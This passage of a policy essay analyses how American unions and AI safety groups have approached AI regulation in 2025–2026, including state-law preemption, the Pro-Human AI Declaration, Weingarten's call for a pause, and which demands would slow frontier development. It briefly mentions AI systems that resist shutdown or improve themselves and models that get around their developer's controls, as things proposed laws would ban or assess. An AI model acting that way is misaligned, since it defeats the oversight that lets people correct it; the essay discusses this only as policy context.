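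Two senators proposed to shorten the ban to five years. The AFL-CIO (2025) called their version "dangerously worse" than the original and asked for the whole provision to be removed. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. No single lobby can explain such a lopsided vote, but the unions had opposed the ban early and in unusual numbers. When the ban was proposed again that autumn as an addition to the defence bill, the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to the House, citing a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Congress again declined to adopt it, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead.

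The proposal most relevant to catastrophic risk is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, it would override state laws on the development of AI but not on its use. On paper, most of the workplace rules that unions care about would survive, while similar federal duties would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal penalties would be higher, at up to $1 million a day.

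Unions opposed it anyway. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions replied with a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. SEIU joined more than 130 groups in a letter described in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In the letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories counted transparency from the largest developers among the draft's "worthwhile provisions" but thought Congress could require it without taking anything away from the states.

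It is hard to judge whether this opposition reduced catastrophic risk. It helped keep states free to pass stricter frontier AI laws, and two groups concerned with AI safety also opposed the override. But it may also have delayed national requirements with higher penalties. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the industry had lost this fight in the Senate and Connecticut but was still arguing for a single national law.

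The campaign did bring unions and AI safety groups together. In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter alongside the AFL-CIO, SEIU and the Writers Guild of America West. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter, which is almost entirely about work. The signatories ask for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling."

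### What the AFL-CIO's institute endorsed

In March 2026 part of the labour movement came close to endorsing a limit on frontier AI development itself. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a list of principles with more than 900 individual signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". It would also ban the design of AI systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Independent reviewers would have to examine highly autonomous systems before development unless it was obvious that people could control them.

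The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm, added a statement that supports "the spirit" of these principles, which is the same level of agreement that the version published by the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked of all signatories. The institute also affirmed the Declaration's five headings, starting with "Keeping Humans in Charge", and listed eight policies it wants from governments, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and training designed around workers. None of the eight mentions superintelligence, self-improvement or shutdown. The one closest to frontier development is a "worker voice within AI R&D", which concerns who takes part in the research, not whether the research should stop.

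Union arguments and the case for banning superintelligence are also in some tension over what AI can do. The institute warns against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable and stresses the technology's limitations, which it says leave many jobs dependent on human knowledge and experience. A ban on superintelligence matters most to people who expect AI to overcome those limitations. A union has more reason to tell employers that its members are hard to replace than that a machine may soon do everything better. The two positions are consistent if one is about current systems and the other about future ones, but a union would have to argue for them differently.

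Some labour leaders describe AI in catastrophic terms. In a press release from the AFL-CIO, Lorena Gonzalez, the president of California's labour federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". The AI principles she was announcing mostly concern the workplace.

### Weingarten's call for a pause

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, went much further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026). She called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks", until there were enforceable safeguards and independent experts to verify them. She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities in ways that people may be unable to follow or control. Both demands would restrict work inside AI laboratories,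 unlike a rule on classroom chatbots.

She had already been moving in this direction in September, when, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, she wrote that warnings about rogue AI agents were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". In June her federation had deferred to the AFL-CIO and declined to support a halt to data centre construction. The two positions are compatible, because a pause on dangerous systems would reduce electricians' work only if AI companies then needed fewer data centres.

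The federation also trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two of which build the kind of system that Weingarten wants to pause. She presents the training academy as a way to understand AI and set conditions for its use, and says she is not asking anyone to walk away from companies that accept binding safeguards. The partnership did not prevent her call for a pause, though critics could reasonably worry that a union with such partners will be slow to confront them. The partnership may also give the union some leverage. AI companies that want a place in classrooms must already make independently certified commitments on student data and safety under the federation's standard. The union could try to add conditions on frontier research, but schools are probably too small a market for that to change what the companies train.

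So far the call is a request to the government, and no strike or contract demand backs it. It is still the clearest support for restraining frontier AI development that any leader of a large American union has given.

### The case for an alliance

Safety advocates have arguments and expert support but few voters who will choose a candidate on this issue alone. The AFL-CIO's unions have millions of members, as well as staff, campaign money and offices in every state. Axios reported from the federation's June convention that its leaders were already pressing possible 2028 presidential candidates to choose between workers and technology companies.

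Unions can also reach both parties. In Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026), a Teamsters spokesperson describes "rousing applause" for Hawley at the union's convention, where the Democrats Cory Booker and Ro Khanna were also well received. The introduction to Hawley's article *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) lists his AI bills, including one on jobs and another on evaluating the risks of advanced systems. A politician like this can offer something to both workers worried about their jobs and people worried about catastrophic risk.

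The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such partnerships work. Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers' profits gave them a reason to help those politicians quietly. Yandle argued that regulation is most likely to last when one group wants it on moral grounds and another profits from it. With AI, safety advocates would provide the moral argument and threatened workers the economic interest, though unions, unlike bootleggers, can be open about their interest.

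A simple example shows what each side could gain. Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Thirty will vote for a bill because it reduces catastrophic risk and 35 because unions want it, and ten of these are the same people. Neither group can pass a bill alone, but a bill with the support of both gets

30 + 35 − 10 = 55 votes

Such an alliance is only useful for safety if the bill does what the safety advocates want, and the partner with money at stake may care more about the details. American environmentalists learned this after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. New power stations had to remove much of the sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Eastern coal producers and the miners' union had wanted such a rule because it removed western coal's advantage. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that it was a very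 expensive way to achieve little for the environment. An AI bill could similarly do little for safety if it required a human to approve every dismissal but didn't restrict the training of dangerous systems.

### Where jobs and safety diverge

Job rules such as Hollywood's contracts and Boston's limits on robotaxis restrict deployment. They do not apply while a developer is still training a system or using it internally, when a dangerous system may already do harm. SB 53 addresses this possibility by requiring large developers to assess the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its controls.

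Job rules could still slow development indirectly by reducing what developers earn. Suppose they cut an AI company's revenue by a share r, the company cuts its spending on training by the same share, and that spending otherwise multiplies by g every year. The company then reaches any given level of spending later by

delay = ln(1/(1 − r)) ÷ ln(g) years

If spending triples every year and the rules cut revenue by 5%, the delay is about 17 days. Even with a 50% cut, the delay is only about seven and a half months. Five percent is a generous guess for the effect of union contracts, since only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

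The example leaves out investors, who fund AI companies for the earnings they expect years from now. A movement that looked likely to spread could frighten them more than its first contracts would. Weingarten's federation addressed the industry's funding more directly in September, when it asked the Treasury to investigate AI companies' debts, partly out of concern for its members' pensions. If regulators then made it harder to borrow for data centres, that could affect frontier development more than any workplace rule. Unions can also back laws that apply inside AI laboratories, as some did with SB 53.

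Job losses may also come too late to help. The clearest effect so far is a shortage of openings for young people, while total employment has kept growing. Firms need time to reorganize around a new technology, as AT&T did with the dial, and a laboratory could build a dangerous system well before most office workers had lost anything. But organized workers often act on losses they expect. Hollywood's writers won their AI rules when chatbots could not write a usable series, and Weingarten made her call without waiting for mass layoffs of teachers. The delay is a much bigger problem for job applicants and others without a union.

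Compensation could divide the two groups even if the timing worked, because a government can replace lost wages but cannot compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act is one example of what workers might be offered. The technology industry would pay into an "AI Horizon Fund", according to his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The supporters quoted there describe money for training, more national service jobs and better unemployment benefits. Weingarten and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien endorsed the bill in September.

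Such a fund could even give workers a stake in AI's growth, as royalties once gave workers a stake in the growth of records and container shipping. If the fund received 1% of the industry's revenue, a pause that cost AI companies $100 billion in sales would cost the fund $1 billion. Industry could also try to split the imaginary coalition above by offering compensation. If 20 of the legislators who had joined for the unions' sake accepted a fund instead, the bill would have 35 votes left.

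The reply is that unions do not have to choose between compensation and restraint. The dockworkers gave up their work rules for money in 1960, but supporters of Kelly's bill have not promised to accept AI in return. Weingarten asked for a pause less than ten weeks after endorsing the bill. Some workers also want more than money. In Jacobs's survey, about a fifth would not leave their jobs even for more than their full salary. An electrician or a teacher can fear a catastrophe for the same reasons as anyone else. But compensation removes the economic motive for restraint that made unions more dependable allies than worried voters.

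Limits in one country also encourage businesses to get around them abroad. When London's dockers refused to handle containers at Tilbury, ships went to the Continent. A foreign AI developer can put Americans at risk without attracting American customers. Weingarten rejects international competition as an excuse for failing to protect the public, but that does not stop a foreign laboratory from creating such a risk.

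A national pause could still help if the country's developers were ahead. If the nearest foreign rival were nine months behind, American laboratories could stop for six months and still lead, provided their rivals did not speed up or steal the work. A longer pause would probably need an international agreement, which would do for AI what coastwide bargaining did for the Pacific dockworkers. Unions can ask governments to negotiate one, but they are unlikely to be able to enforce it with strikes, especially in China, where workers cannot legally form independent unions.

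Finally, few of the workers whom AI threatens can interrupt frontier development. A strike by actors stops films and a strike by truck drivers stops deliveries, but neither stops a training run. Construction workers come closer because AI companies need new data centres, but these workers mostly gain from the boom. The researchers and engineers who carry out frontier development have the most direct control over it.

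### The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Weingarten wants to ban a similar process, while the employees asked for a way to control its speed.

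AI researchers differ from almost every other group in this history because a company that loses many of its best researchers at once cannot quickly replace them. In the earlier model, this means D is large. OpenAI's staff demonstrated their leverage in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within days. Employees who wanted a pause could make the same threat.

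AI company employees have weaker reasons to stop work than dockworkers who could be replaced by a crane. Many own shares in their employer, so a successful model can make them rich even if it later replaces them. Most have no union to organize a stoppage or discipline those who keep working. If the staff of one company stopped work, its competitors would gain, and the company could hire people who were less worried. Hollywood actors had the same problem with consent to digital replicas, because a studio could replace an actor who refused with one who agreed.

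AI company employees can ask the government to regulate every company, so that the one whose staff spoke up first is not put at a disadvantage. But they then depend on politicians to act, and a letter to the government does not alone interrupt their employer's work. Forming a union would help them with pay and conditions, but their employer generally would not have to bargain over what it develops.

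If AI systems take over most of the research, a company could keep operating through a walkout, as Murdoch's newspapers did at Wapping. Employees will therefore have the most leverage before that automation has gone very far. Until then, they can also provide information that no outside union has. SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but lawmakers removed contractors, including outside experts who test models, from this protection.

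### Which demands would slow frontier development

The demands that unions and their possible allies have made differ greatly in how far they would restrain the most capable systems:

| Demand | Where it appears | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and pay for digital replicas | Actors' contracts and state laws | Almost none |
| Human drivers in automated vehicles | Teamsters' bills and city proposals | Little, since testing can continue |
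| Limits on automated dismissal | California's SB 947 | Almost none |
| Industry-funded help for displaced workers | Senator Kelly's bill | Little, unless the tax is very high |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | California's SB 53 | Little delay, but possibly safer conduct |
| Liability for developers | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Some, if courts can make developers pay |
| Halt to data centre construction | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Substantial, but delayed |
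| Pause on dangerous frontier systems | Weingarten and Sanders | Direct |
| Ban on superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration and Sanders | Direct, once a project falls under the definition |

Unions have used their strongest methods for the demands in the first three rows, striking over replicas, suing over driverless trucks and sponsoring a bill on automated dismissal. On the last two, they have so far mainly issued statements. On 30 November, the day before Weingarten's call, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* set out an agenda in a series produced with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Its main proposal is to make it easier for workers to bargain with employers over the use of AI.

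A halt to data centre construction would work slowly because companies could keep training in their existing centres and shift capacity there from serving customers to training. It would restrict frontier development most once those centres were no longer enough. It would also affect ordinary uses of AI, which makes it a blunt way to prevent a catastrophe. However, it may be easier to check than a rule about training because building sites are hard to hide.

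Liability would make developers more careful about harms they could afford to pay for, but it works less well for the largest harms. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It might release the model to earn $2 billion, even though the expected harm to everyone else was far greater. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if any insurer would cover such a risk. The Declaration's criminal penalties for executives would add a threat that doesn't depend on the company's assets.

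Pauses and bans depend on how the law identifies a dangerous system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced legislation in September that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. Weingarten's pause covers systems with potentially catastrophic risks, so somebody would have to judge those risks before training was complete. A fixed limit on computing power is easier to enforce but may go out of date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that models below SB 1047's threshold might become dangerous while larger ones could turn out to be harmless. It proposed letting a state agency update the threshold every year from 2027.
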